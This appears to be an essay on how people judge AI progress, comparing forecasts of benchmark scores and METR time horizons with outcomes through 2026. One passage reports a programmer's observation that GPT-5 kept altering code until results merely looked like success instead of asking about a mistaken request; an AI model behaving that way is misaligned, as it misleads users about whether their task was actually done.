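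The launch of GPT-5 also put people off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something like a PhD-level adviser on any topic, but technical faults marred the first days and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. Careful observers who measured GPT-5 also found no dramatic jump. Some of the disappointment was therefore reasonable and can't be put down to people's standards.

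### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o in particular, and OpenAI soon made it available again. These users preferred the old model even though they had access to a more capable one, so people don't always think less of a system after it has been surpassed.

Users who stayed loyal to GPT-4o mostly missed the way it talked to them. A new model can be better at repairing software without being better to talk to, so they may not have thought GPT-4o had been surpassed in conversation. Their loyalty is evidence against a general rule that people discount whatever is old, but it is weak evidence of how they would judge an old agent's work.

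Users' preferences among agents can also differ from test scores. In the comments on tdko's posts, one programmer preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5, although METR had given Sonnet 4.5 a shorter time horizon. When a request rested on a mistaken assumption, Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped and asked, while GPT-5 kept changing the code until the result looked something like success. The programmer suspected that asking for clarification, which is what a user wants, lowers a model's score on METR's tasks.

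### Two different crowds

Quotations exaggerate the shifting baseline if the early praise and the later contempt come from different people. In May 2026, METR published its estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of excited posts on X, including one suggesting that AI was "taking off". A writer in 2027 could compare one of those posts with a bored user's complaint and conclude that opinion had turned, even if neither person had changed their mind.

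Editors also choose which parts of a statement to quote. The *Financial Times* article on stalling progress quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like human-level AI. It left out his next sentence, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper changed the article after he complained. Someone collecting first reactions to GPT-5 from the original version would have wrongly counted him among those who thought progress was stalling.

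### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts are more useful than headlines because they state in advance what would count as a surprise. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI would stand a year later. These are the median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
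|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3's announcement) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3's announcement) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

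The group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated it on Cybench, and was almost exactly right on FrontierMath. It underestimated revenue by nearly half. The starting figure for revenue was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, growth at the high end of what many forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

These answers suggest another reason why people react mildly to good results. Someone who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified had no reason to be amazed by 81%, even if their standards didn't change afterwards. The forecasters weren't typical of the public, though. They came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

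The AI 2027 scenario was more ambitious. In April 2025, it predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the score reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. Across all the numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They later added that newer data put it closer to 75%.

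The grade depends on the scoring rule. *AI 2027* came with a graph of 80% time horizons that contained an error, and real horizons grew only 0.66 times as fast as its line. Measured against a corrected central path from the authors' own model, they grew 1.04 times as fast. So the same horizons make the forecast either much too high or about right. (Naam, who compares it with work inside AI companies, finds it too high by a factor of more than 100.)

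*Checking in on AI-2027* argues that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks rather than months late. But it relies partly on OSWorld-Verified, while the scenario used the original OSWorld. The SWE-bench Verified prediction certainly took longer to come true, since the best score was still about 81% at the end of the year.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also found the arguments that AI progress might be very fast in 2025 fairly compelling. He said such progress could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

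Greenblatt also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about six hours by April 2026, or just under ten hours if we start from its longer horizon on METR's January task set. METR's estimate for the early Mythos, released that month, was at least 16 hours, so he had corrected too far. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he almost doubled the 15% again, to a little under 30%.

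### Forecasts that were too low

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, now works at METR. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

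METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20 and, after correcting its fitting error on March 3, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. The 24-hour forecast hadn't failed, but the model was already halfway there with ten months to go. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She didn't take the noisy 12-hour estimate literally, and also looked at the individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

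Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November trend, which reaches 200 hours in July 2027, implies about 57 hours at the end of December 2026. That is above the top of her January range and well below her March guess, so the first may have been too low and the second too high. Naam cites a lower figure from Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's internal index puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. That would still be above her January median, but within her range.

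Such forecasts may become impossible to score. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before, but that human teams usually divide a project that takes months into smaller pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any length, given good enough records and other agents to manage the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but if it works even partly, forecasts of 100 hours and 1,000 hours could describe much the same agent.

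Sceptics' forecasts missed by more. In the summer of 2025, Cole Wyeth, commenting on tdko's posts, recalled predicting that models would fall behind even the slower trend from before reasoning models, before they reached tasks of eight to 16 hours. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came in slightly behind GPT-5 that October, Wyeth took it as support for his prediction. He acknowledged that new results might soon prove him wrong, which they did by April 2026.

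Another commenter there also doubted that progress would be fast, and was right about the next four months. The faulty AI 2027 graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and this commenter doubted that any model would get anywhere near it that year. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by the end of the year was 32 minutes. Both commenters saw the same score for GPT-5 and thought progress was slower than people had feared, but the other commenter was wrong about the next nine months.

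### The revisions of November 2026

The AI 2027 team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it moved them later, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports. His own estimate was then around 2030. By April 2026, he had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the team's forecasts hardly changed.

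Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Until then, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. The team's own model, with his settings, had given a chance of less than 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. (These forecasts use several different milestones, so the dates don't form a single series.)

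The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the same week. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away", according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that he also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

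Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people should have made these changes months earlier and worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His criticism that people were late does not rest only on hindsight, because he can point to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

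Forecasters who publish their numbers can't easily claim to have expected an advance they didn't predict, and several have described being surprised by both faster and slower progress than they forecast. Their accounts are good evidence that not every advance seemed obvious at the time. They are much weaker evidence about the shifting baseline, because forecasts are about future models, not earlier ones. Cotra could double her estimate for December whether her opinion of GPT-4 had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

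### Asking the same people twice

The surviving statements about GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 come mostly from different people answering different questions. A study planned in advance could fix this. When a new agent comes out, researchers would ask a few hundred users to watch recordings of its work and rate them, then rate them again later. The users would also say how useful the agent is to them and how large an advance it is over earlier ones. The study should include people who aren't impressed, because if it followed only enthusiasts, their average rating would probably fall the second time by chance alone.

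A year later, the same people would rate the same recordings and answer the same questions. The question about the advance would still refer to the release date. Half of them, chosen at random, would first watch a newer agent do the same jobs. They would also try to recall their original answers.

The shifting-baseline effect would appear if people lowered their ratings of how big an advance the agent was *when it came out*, without having learned anything new about the tests or the models before it. Lower ratings of its usefulness would not show bias, because better tools are now available. If only people who had just seen the newer agent lowered their ratings of the old one, the cause would be the direct comparison rather than gradual change over the year. If ratings held steady both for them and for people who had not just seen it, the effect would be too small to explain much of what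 people now say about old agents.

The number of participants needed is manageable. If individual ratings on a ten-point scale typically change by about two points either way, researchers would need about 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of half a point. Detecting a half-point difference between the two groups would take about 500. The survey of 2025 forecasts had 421 participants. If 40% of a group that size came back after a year, the remaining 168 or so would be enough for the first comparison but not the second.
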